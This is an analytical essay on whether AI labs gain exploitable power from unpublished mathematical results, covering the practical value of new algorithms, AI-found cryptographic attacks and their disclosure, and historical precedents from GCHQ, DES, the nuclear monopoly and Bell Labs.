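3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. After decades without progress, many computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

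For 3SUM, the new exponent reduces the work by a factor of n²/n^1.9992, or n^0.0008. With a trillion numbers, that factor is about 1.02. A million processors, each taking a billion steps a second, would need about 32 years to run the textbook method, and the new exponent would save about eight months. Halving the work would require a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For shortest paths in a network of a million points, the factor is about 1.007.

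These figures leave out the constants, which are fixed multipliers not included in the exponent. If the new method's constant were 3% larger than the old one's, the gain at a trillion numbers would disappear. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constants "enormous" and say the algorithms may be impractical in their current form.

They also expect that the exponents can be reduced further. An exponent of 1.9 for 3SUM would save a factor of about 16 on a trillion numbers, which could be useful if the constants were small. They had already found slightly better exponents with Claude's help but left them out of the paper because the algorithms were much more complicated, which is an innocent reason for not publishing a result.

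The new Fourier transform algorithm could be more useful. A Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and phones and medical scanners compute it constantly. The usual algorithm takes about n log n operations for n data points. OpenAI proved in November that about n√(log n) are enough, as Maier reported in December. For a million points, the logarithm (base two) is about 20, so the new algorithm needs fewer operations by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, ignoring constant factors. Even if the constant factors are similar, a chip might not compute the transform 4.5 times faster, because it also spends time moving data in and out of memory.

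The practical value of OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming is harder to quantify. Its advantage lies in inputs with very long numbers, but most software works with about 16 digits. Airlines and factories already solve very large linear programmes with older methods. A polynomial algorithm can also take a very long time to run. For example, a limit of n⁵ steps would count as polynomial, but for 100,000 variables it would allow 10^25 steps, or about 320 years on the same million processors.

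OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has even less direct use. It concerns 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a long list of three-part conditions. According to Aaronson, the new algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√(log n)). With 1,000 variables and a constant of one in the exponent, that is about 10^165 steps. The best earlier methods need at most about 1.307^n steps, or 10^116, which is far fewer but still impractical. By the same rough formula, the new algorithm would be faster only above about a million variables, where both step counts have more than 130,000 digits.

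| New result | Example | Saving before hidden constants |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | A trillion numbers | Factor of about 1.02 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | A million points | Factor of about 1.007 |
| Fourier transform | A million data points | Factor of about 4.5 |
| Linear programming | 100,000 variables | Depends on the power of n in the bound |
| 3SAT | 1,000 variables | None; older methods are faster |

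A secret algorithm would be most valuable to a company that runs the same computation on a huge scale, as the labs do when they train models. A 2% saving on a billion dollars of computing is worth $20 million, and nobody outside the lab would notice it. But training a model does not involve solving 3SUM, so a lab would need a faster algorithm for the calculations it runs in training.

### Why most theorems give their owner nothing to exploit

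A sceptic could also point out that most of the famous results of 2026 do not contain a useful algorithm. The Riemann hypothesis is an example. Some algorithms in number theory have guarantees that depend on hypotheses of this kind, but anyone could run those algorithms and see whether they worked before there was a proof. A company that had kept the proof secret would have been more certain than its rivals, but it could not have computed anything they couldn't.

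Other theorems establish that something is impossible. A company that knew early of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture could have avoided wasting some effort on better approximations. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture rules out a class of quantum speedups that, as Aaronson writes, most experts did not expect to exist. It does not affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers or the use of quantum computers to simulate chemistry. Physical Superintelligence had the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture for weeks before announcing it, but probably had little use for it in that time.

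The typical theorem gives its owner nothing to exploit, but a lab needs only one exception. If one result in a thousand were exploitable, a batch of 372, the size of the October 6 release, would have a 31% chance of containing at least one. Nobody has measured the true rate, and it may be far lower. However, a lab that wanted an advantage would choose problems where a secret answer is worth the most, many of them in cryptography, rather than pick at random.

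### What AI has found in cryptography

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for anyone to solve in a reasonable time. If a model finds a quicker way to solve one, every system that depends on that problem becomes weaker, whether or not its owners know about the method.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two results by the model Claude Mythos Preview. One concerns HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which computers use to confirm who sent a message or wrote a program. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard designed to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude found a better attack in about 60 hours. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, though the larger versions remained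 impractical to break.

The second result concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), probably the most widely used cipher in the world. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds. Claude made attacks on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. Researchers study this version, but nobody uses it. The faster attacks still require the victim to encrypt about 4 × 10^31 messages chosen by the attacker. Neither result affects any system in use.

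Each result cost about $100,000 in computing at Anthropic's public prices, and the employee who guided the HAWK work was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The need for money and expertise is therefore a weak barrier to this kind of research. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a separate team also attacked HAWK, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and a different mathematical route.

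HAWK is a scheme that uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The main new standards for resisting quantum computers also use lattices. One of them, ML-KEM, already protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages in Signal and iMessage (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

OpenAI's August release included a result on lattice cryptography, according to Axios. It did not break the deployed standards, since the best known attacks on them were still far from practical at the end of November. The same month, a paper by a human researcher, Daniel Simon, presented an argument that, if correct, would have undermined the security of ML-KEM and similar schemes against quantum computers. Keyfactor, a security company, reports that other cryptographers published a refutation about two weeks later, on 15 August. They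 could do so only because Simon had made his argument public.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a larger set of lattice results, this time from unreleased Claude models. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the most prominent one as a quantum algorithm that has an advantage only when a scheme's degree, one of its parameters, is extremely large. ML-KEM keeps the degree at 256. At that size, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older ones, and even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few. The group of outside cryptographers expects others to improve the attack but does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems.

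The 3SUM algorithm is useless for business because it improves a formula without bringing a practical gain. The new attack has the same limitation, which protects ML-KEM, at least for now. Ryan advises people who already use the lattice standards to take no immediate action, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack.

Results in one area can still have consequences in another. In a footnote, the Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The attacks run on ordinary computers, but they take only slightly less than exponential time and do not threaten deployed systems. Still, the refutation had looked like pure theory, and OpenAI had announced it only about a month earlier.

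### Who learns of a weakness first

A lab that finds a weakness in an encryption scheme can't simply publish everything at once, as AGMAI asked OpenAI to do with ordinary theorems. If the weakness could be exploited in practice, publication would give criminals a working attack before anyone could replace the scheme. The usual approach is responsible disclosure, in which the discoverer first tells the people who can fix the problem.

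Anthropic notified HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of both July papers to the US government and industry partners. In November it gave several outside cryptographers two weeks with the lattice results before publication.

| Finding | Who knew before the public | When the public learned | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Its designers, the US government and industry partners | 28 July | None |
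| Seven-round AES | The US government and industry partners | 28 July | None |
| Claude's lattice results | Outside cryptographers and the US government | 30 November | None so far |
| Undisclosed findings | The US government and at least one company | 2 December, without details | Some systems affected, but no immediate and widespread threat |

The undisclosed findings matter most to the argument about power. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government secrets and spies on foreign communications, urged operators of sensitive systems to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster. It and two other US agencies said in a statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms, or say whether the discoveries went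 beyond those already public (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

The agencies may partly have meant the lattice results. But the NSA referred to several companies, and it still recommends the lattice-based standards in its guidance. It also suggests a larger version of RSA, an older and widely used scheme, as a stopgap for systems that nobody can upgrade yet. The NSA would be unlikely to do that if it believed someone could already break RSA at that size.

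Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that it had been "briefed on something" but that he could not give all the details. He said there was still time before anyone released the techniques, which suggests that at least one of them is unpublished. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes these remarks, but its headline goes well beyond the agencies' statement. Prince also told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common type of encryption, was compromised, which appeared to contradict the agencies' advice.

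Cloudflare could act on what it knew, and it moved its own deadline for the switch to 2027 (*Latest Quantum Security, PQC, Post-Quantum, Crypto-Agility News*, 2026). A hospital or a small bank had to decide how urgent the problem was without knowing what it was. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed the government's call to speed up the switch. Some of them may have known the details, but their customers had to take the advice on trust.

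Early knowledge was also worth money. Cloudflare's shares rose by more than 10% and Anthropic's by more than 5% after the warning, according to Tangermann. Someone with advance knowledge could have traded on it, although there is no evidence that anyone did.

The labs told the government and held back details that could have helped attackers, as security researchers normally do. But the labs decided whom to tell, and the public could not check whether they had told the government everything.

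### How a secret break differs from a secret proof

If OpenAI keeps a proof about fluid flow secret, other mathematicians may waste time trying to prove the same result. A lab that secretly broke a common encryption scheme could do wider harm, because the public relies on encryption to protect things like bank accounts.

A mathematician gets no credit for a proof until it is public, but an attack on a cryptographic scheme is most valuable while it stays secret, because its targets would replace the scheme if they knew. The attack's owner also doesn't need a referee or a Lean proof if they can show that it works by recovering a real key. Anthropic could test its HAWK attack from end to end, but its AES attack needed far too much computation to run, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident in the result.

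Even a short lead could do lasting damage if it were used to break encryption. The labs' models seem to be one to three months ahead of what the public can use, but organisations take years to replace their encryption. A US executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish replacing theirs, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and new encryption won't protect data they have already copied.

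A company that found a way to read encrypted messages would still need to obtain the messages, and AI labs do not normally tap cables or intercept phone calls. Intelligence agencies do, and they have kept cryptographic discoveries secret before. A secret break would therefore be most dangerous if a lab shared it with a government that wanted to use it. nonplus ranked a similar partnership, between a company and a head of government, among the most likely routes to extreme power. Forging signatures would require less help, because an attacker could use a fake signature to pass off malicious software as a genuine update or to steal cryptocurrency.

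Other groups are working on the same problems. *Latest Quantum Security, PQC, Post-Quantum, Crypto-Agility News* lists AI-assisted results from Google and from researchers in Singapore and China in November alone. A Google DeepMind result made attacks on 1,024-bit RSA easier, but the company says the result does not threaten the 2,048-bit keys in common use. Three groups also claimed faster attacks on elliptic curves, though the older method remains quicker at any realistic key size. With so many groups searching, a lab could not count on being the only one with a break for long. Once a rival had it too, the lab would have less power, but nobody would be safer, because the rival might also use it.

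Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told The Wall Street Journal that the November paper might not mean much in practice, but he worries that AI may be getting very good at breaking such systems. Anthropic says that a year before its July results, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

### Whether the ability carries over to other fields

The third route is through general reasoning ability, and it does not depend on any particular theorem. If a model is good at mathematics because it reasons well in general, the lab may have a lead in every field that needs reasoning. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference that much of science combines engineering and mathematics, according to Axios. He expects models to become "once-in-a-generation scientists" in important fields within a year. Brown has an obvious interest in saying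 so, but part of his claim can be tested.

Theoretical physics is a good first case because it uses a lot of mathematics but has different aims. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from experts, on topics from fluid flow to black holes. A leading specialist would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. Many are published calculations changed enough that nobody could look up the answer. One problem, for example, is to do a black hole calculation in four dimensions that an earlier paper did in five.

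The researchers gave the problems to five AI agents without hints. Each agent could write and run programs, and attempted the problems once with web search and once without. To make marking objective, the researchers asked for numerical answers that were hard to guess.

| Agent's model | Correct with web search | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
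| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Astra's 50 attempts with web search cost $116, or about $2.33 each. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the experts' solutions contained errors and Astra was right. In one run of 50 problems, a score of 49 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. The gap between Astra and the two open-weight models, DeepSeek and GLM, is much too large to be due to chance.

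This is strong evidence that a model that does well in mathematics can also do difficult physics calculations. It is weaker evidence that one ability produces the other, because the labs also train their models on physics. The models' scores barely changed without web search, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the models have memorised much of the literature. A lab could test the connection directly by giving one copy of a model extra training in mathematics and comparing its physics score with that of an otherwise identical copy.

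The physics problems also resemble mathematics in that each has a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems and note that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. In their experience, which they could not quantify, agents are poor at judging which problems are worth pursuing and at switching to a related question when the original one proves too hard. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, tests whether models can work out what follows when the conditions of a theory change. Models still fail on it because of gaps in their arguments, mistakes about a theory's structure, and algebra errors.

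OpenAI was already selling Astra, so anyone with a few dollars could use it for the same calculations. This part of Astra's ability therefore gave OpenAI no exclusive power over physics. An internal model might be better at choosing problems or building theories, but nobody has published a comparable test of one. Chandra and colleagues expect harder problems to need more resources, and they worry about fair access to those resources.

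How much a lab could gain from better reasoning varies by field. In biology, researchers still have to grow cells and run clinical trials, so a better idea might save months of thought but still take years to become a drug. In finance, a lab could trade on a model's conclusions within seconds, and a trading strategy works best while nobody else knows it. But the lab would also need data and capital, and would compete with firms that have spent decades looking for the same patterns. AI research may suit the labs best, because they already own the computers for the experiments.

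### What secret exploitation would look like

There is no public evidence that a lab has used an unpublished mathematical result against anyone or to make money in secret. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since decrypting a recorded message leaves no trace on the victim's computer.

Some other uses would be easier to spot. A thief who broke the signatures that protect a cryptocurrency would have to move the coins in transactions that everyone can see. One theft could result from a stolen password, but thefts from many well-protected accounts with nothing else in common would suggest a mathematical break. Investigators would also become suspicious if valid signatures appeared on software that the supposed author had never signed.

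If a lab traded on its model's insights, the trades might show up in its accounts. Anthropic went public in the autumn, so investors would expect it to explain a large profit that did not come from selling AI. A private investment fund with selective access to an internal model would have to disclose much less. A faster algorithm used inside a lab's own data centres would be hardest to detect, because outsiders would see only lower costs, which could equally come from better chips.

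Companies may also reveal what they know through their actions. Outsiders could infer from Cloudflare's new deadline that the company took the threat seriously, even though Prince could not describe it. If a lab suddenly stopped using a common encryption scheme without explanation, cryptographers would have good reason to look for a weakness in it.

Labs could reduce the need for such guesswork. The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants them to report which systems they have tried to break, which ones they could not break and how much effort they spent on each. A lab could still lie, but it would risk another team later finding the weakness and asking why a more capable model had missed it.

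## Precedents from secret state research

Governments kept important discoveries in mathematics and physics to themselves long before AI companies could. Their record gives some idea of how long a secret lead lasts and what its owner does with it. People on different sides of the AI debate already cite this history, mostly the part about cryptography.

### Which precedents people invoke

In early December 2026 the NSA was considering limits on AI research into code-breaking, including security clearances for researchers. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, compares the plan with the US government's failed attempt in the 1990s to control the use and export of strong encryption. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted in the story, expects the new effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research that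 Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), also expects AI's mathematical abilities to spread quickly to anyone with a subscription, but he does not rely on a precedent.

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) argues that a lab that broke public-key encryption might be sworn to secrecy, because intelligence agencies have tended to keep quiet when they discovered that a cipher was broken. The article also gives a more hopeful precedent. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method by which a quantum computer could break common encryption. No such computer existed, but because the method was public, cryptographers began looking for replacements almost at once.

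The 1990s are a weaker precedent for Soghoian's view than they seem. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporters could usually sell only versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. But the mathematics of stronger encryption was already in textbooks, and programmers abroad could use it. Bruce Schneier writes in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026) that even the NSA's cryptographers kept a copy of his *Applied Cryptography*, a survey of public research, by their desks, though they were not allowed to cite it. By contrast, outsiders would have to discover an internal model's unpublished result for themselves before they could use it.

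Earlier discoveries that really were secret make better comparisons. Two such comparisons, with the British discovery of public-key cryptography and with the years when only the United States had the bomb, come from history rather than from the dispute. None of these writers mentions the British discovery, and Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium is about the material, not the American monopoly. A reader's comment on the technology news site LWN (2025) mentioned differential cryptanalysis, an attack on ciphers, but in an argument about encryption standards, not AI labs.

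Five questions help to compare such cases:

1. Who held the lead?
2. How long did it last?
3. What ended it?
4. What did the holder do with it?
5. What did outsiders lose?

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armies spent a lot of effort moving keys safely. James Ellis worked at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. In January 1970 he argued in an internal paper that sharing a secret key was unnecessary in principle. A recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a second one private for unlocking them, though Ellis had no practical way to do this.

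Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a method of public-key encryption in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n. To send a number m, the sender raises it to the power n, divides by n and transmits the remainder. Recovering m is easy for someone who knows p and q, but nobody knew a fast way to work them out from n.

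With the primes 3 and 5, for example, n is 15. The message 2 becomes 8, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. The recipient uses p and q to work out which powers of 8 to take, in this case 8³ and 8¹. Dividing 8³ by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, and so does dividing 8¹ by 3. The only number below 15 that fits both is 2, the original message.

In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson began to work out how two people could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the general idea of public keys and a method like Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed in 1977 with RSA, of which Cocks's scheme is a special case. GCHQ was almost seven years ahead on the general idea, less than four on a practical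 cipher and two or three on key exchange.

GCHQ did very little with this lead, because the arithmetic was slow on the computers of the time and the agency was wary of relying on an untested idea. It told the NSA about the work but did not acknowledge it publicly until December 1997, 21 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper and a few weeks after Ellis died. By Diffie's account, Ellis once told him that the outsiders had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had.

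Outsiders lost at most a few years of progress, when few people had a computer and nobody shopped online. The three British researchers lost more, because others got the credit for two decades. The case suggests that a discovery can be worth little to an owner who neither uses nor publishes it. It also shows how badly outsiders can misjudge a lead. Until 1997 almost everyone believed that academics had been first, because the public record did not show what GCHQ had known in 1974. Someone who judges the labs only by their published theorems could make the same mistake.

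### Differential cryptanalysis

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed with advice from the NSA. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round, eight small tables replace groups of six bits with groups of four. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the tables, and some outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

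The tables in fact protected DES against an attack that IBM researchers had known by 1974. The attacker gets the victim to encrypt many pairs of messages, x and x′, that differ in chosen places. Those places are written x ⊕ x′, where ⊕ compares two strings of bits and marks each position where they disagree. DES mixes in each round's key, k, with the same operation, and the key then cancels out of the difference:

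(x ⊕ k) ⊕ (x′ ⊕ k) = x ⊕ x′

The attacker can therefore follow the difference, without knowing the key, until the difference reaches one of the tables. A table turns a given difference into some new differences more often than others. If the attacker can chain these biases across enough rounds, they can work out part of the key from a large number of pairs. IBM chose tables that kept the biases small.

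Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM researchers, said in 1994 that the reasons for the tables were kept secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked on many other ciphers. The United States would then have lost an advantage over other countries. Accounts differ on whether the NSA already knew of the attack or learned of it from IBM.

The lead lasted about 16 years. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then working in Israel, published the attack under the name differential cryptanalysis. Their later version for the full DES was impractical because it needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, more than a thousand terabytes of data. Other ciphers were much more vulnerable. A Japanese company had introduced FEAL in 1987 as a fast alternative to DES, but its eight-round version could be broken with about 2,000 chosen messages.

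DES users had benefited from the secret without knowing it, while FEAL users were exposed to anyone who knew the attack. There is no public evidence that the NSA used the attack against FEAL users, but an agency that reads foreign communications would have had strong reason to try and to keep it secret.

The NSA protected DES in some ways, but it also supported the 56-bit key, which Diffie and Hellman criticised as too short. They estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The NSA acted as one would expect if it wanted a cipher that it could break but most other attackers could not.

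The reader on LWN contrasted the tables with Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The NSA insisted on certain constants in it, and anyone who knew how the agency had chosen them could predict the generator's output. The change the NSA requested to the tables made one standard safer, while its constants made another weaker, and outsiders could not tell at the time which they were getting. A customer who takes a lab's encryption advice without seeing the mathematics behind it has the same problem.

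### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and after the bombing of Hiroshima this was public knowledge.

That knowledge helped to end the monopoly, because other governments could be sure that a bomb was possible. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes gave it similar encouragement, although the rumour was wrong. The Soviet Union had capable physicists, and it had spies in the American project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Its first bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

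American officials overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. That estimate was off by almost four years, nearly as long as the monopoly lasted.

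The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within 24 days of the first nuclear test, killing an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. It has not used a nuclear weapon in war since. Its nuclear monopoly did not force the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe or prevent the blockade of Berlin in 1948.

Some of this restraint was deliberate. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy, but President Truman did not make that threat. In 1946 the United States proposed handing atomic energy to an international authority while keeping its own bombs until inspections were working, and the Soviet Union refused. The United States also had few bombs (9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948), so it could not have been sure that they would win a war.

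British scientists helped the United States build the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the US government from sharing its nuclear secrets even with allies. Britain had to build its own bomb and did not test one until 1952. Mathematicians given selective access to a lab's models could lose it just as abruptly, and few of them could build a replacement.

| Question | Public-key cryptography | Differential cryptanalysis | Nuclear weapons |
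|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the lead? | GCHQ, which told the NSA | IBM and the NSA | The United States |
| How long did it last? | From two to almost seven years, depending on the discovery | About 16 years | About four years |
| What ended it? | Independent discovery by academics | Independent discovery by academics | Soviet research, helped by spies |
| What did the holder do with it? | Very little | Strengthened DES; any use against other ciphers is secret | Bombed two cities, then held the weapon in reserve |
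| What did outsiders lose? | A few years of progress, and credit for the discoverers | The knowledge needed to design safe ciphers | Many lives in Japan; access for Britain |

### How far to trust the reassuring reading

An optimist can find support in all three cases, since others caught up each time and no holder used its lead to take over the world. GCHQ's lead ended before most people had any use for the discovery.

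But the holders may have been restrained because they could do little more. GCHQ lacked fast enough computers, and the United States lacked bombs. Neither case shows how an organisation behaves when it can exploit a large lead easily and immediately. The United States also bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which weakens the claim that its case ended well.

The choice of cases can also make leads look shorter than they are. Public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis are famous because outsiders rediscovered them and the holders later admitted what they had known. A secret that nobody has rediscovered cannot be included. Suppose that agencies made ten secret discoveries in 1990, five of which would stay secret for 10 years and five for 60. A historian in 2026 would know only about the first five and would conclude that such secrets last 10 years, although the true average is 35.

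Even the official record has gaps. Schneier (2025), in *The NSA's "Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)"*, noted that the NSA had released its own history of code-breaking with many passages blacked out. This second release had only slightly fewer redactions than the one from 2019. The history stops in 1987, so even an unredacted copy would not cover the decades since.

One suspected secret may have surfaced in the week of the NSA's encryption warning. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) suggests that the labs' undisclosed finding concerns elliptic curves and that the NSA had known about it for at least 11 years. In 2015 the agency dropped the common 256-bit curves from its list of approved methods and required 384-bit ones. It also restored RSA to the list, at a lower nominal security level, and advised suppliers that had not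 yet moved to elliptic curves against spending much on the switch.

The NSA's stated reason in 2015 was progress towards quantum computers. Wang finds this unconvincing because quantum computers threaten RSA as well as elliptic curves, and no machine at the time could come close to breaking either. But a cautious agency might prefer larger curves simply because they leave a wider safety margin if attacks improve, and it might tell suppliers to wait to save them from changing systems twice. The argument is circumstantial, and Wang calls it a suspicion.

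A British official has also contradicted Wang's theory. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the "discovery is new", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. His statement is direct evidence against the theory but not conclusive, because the NSA might not have told its British partner how long it had known, and neither agency would want to admit to such a secret.

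People have read too much into such hints before. A US intelligence budget leaked in 2013 referred to "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". In Wired's *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities* (2013), Schneier doubted that the mathematics of encryption had failed. He worried more about software bugs, bad passwords and badly designed products, which can let an agency get around encryption without having to break it.

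Wang also argues that AI has made it impossible to keep mathematical results secret for long, because a Chinese model would find the same result within months or a year. This is plausible for results that a current model can reach, and it would be far shorter than the 16 years that differential cryptanalysis stayed secret. Faster rediscovery is less reassuring for encryption, because new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use, according to AI Frontiers.

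### Where a company differs from a state

The biggest difference is that GCHQ had a few ideas, whereas a lab has a model that can produce new results every week. GCHQ's lead on those ideas ended once academics had found them. When Alpöge and Buckmaster proved more about Navier–Stokes than OpenAI had, they overtook it on one problem, but OpenAI still had its model. To end a lab's lead altogether, outsiders need a model as good as the lab's own, which would let them catch up in many areas at once.

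Publishing also helps a company attract customers, investors and staff, so in July Anthropic published attacks on ciphers that an intelligence agency would probably have classified. GCHQ could keep its researchers quiet for decades because they risked prison if they talked. A lab can sue an employee who leaks and offer shares to one who stays, but it cannot stop a mathematician from joining a rival and working on the same problem.

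States can, however, extend their secrecy to companies, as the NSA did with IBM. By 2026 the agency was asking AI labs to keep their own results secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the government asked them to pause.

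The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. Geo News' sources say the labs paused at the NSA's request, so the pause, like Truman's restraint, is weak evidence of what the holder of such a capability would do if unconstrained.

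AI differs from nuclear weapons in how much a spy can steal. A spy could take the design of a bomb but not the factories that made its plutonium, so the Soviet Union needed years to build one even with Fuchs's help. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished product and would need only enough chips to run it. According to VandeHei, US intelligence officials worry that China could steal the labs' code-breaking work. A theft could erase a lab's lead of a few months in a single day. That would reduce the lab's power, but it would also give the capability to someone who had not agreed to any limits on it.

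States and companies also answer to different people. A lab's chief executive answers to a board and to investors, who may gain from the lab's lead. Truman had to face voters, and in 1946 Congress moved control of nuclear weapons from the army to a civilian commission. Congress could decide who should control the bomb because its existence was public. But elections did nothing to restrain GCHQ or the NSA over discoveries that voters had never heard of.

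## Precedents from private companies

Companies cannot classify discoveries as GCHQ could, but they have kept others out with patents, contracts and secrecy about their methods, or by owning something too expensive to duplicate. Writers on AI have compared the labs with the American telephone monopoly, the railroads and the East India Company. They seldom mention the private effort to sequence the human genome, which provides some of the best evidence of how a short private lead harms everyone else.

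### Bell Labs and its patents

In the 1950s American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) controlled 98% of the long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85% of the local ones. It bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, and had its own research company, Bell Labs. Bell Labs employed about 2,000 scientists and engineers in 1950, roughly 1% of the country's total. Its staff invented the transistor and the solar cell, and Claude Shannon founded information theory there.

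Bell Labs published much of its research. Shannon's theory appeared in the company's own technical journal in 1948, and any engineer could use it. Patents on inventions are also published, but they let the owner stop others from using them. In 1949 the US government sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license its patents. AT&T settled in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforceable agreement that required it to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

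Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) lists the decree among the government decisions that made room for the internet economy. It urges governments to protect access to AI before a few companies fully control it.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) tested whether the decree helped other inventors. The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. New patents cite the earlier ones they build on, so the economists counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. According to the 2020 journal version, they compared these counts with those for closely matched patents that did not belong to Bell.

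Citations of Bell's patents rose by 17% in the first five years, or about 1,000 extra citations. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the additional patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars.

All of the gain came from outside telecommunications, where 58% of Bell's patents had their main use. There was no increase in telephone equipment. Competitors could now use Bell's patents, but they had almost nobody to sell to, because AT&T's local companies were the main customers and they kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

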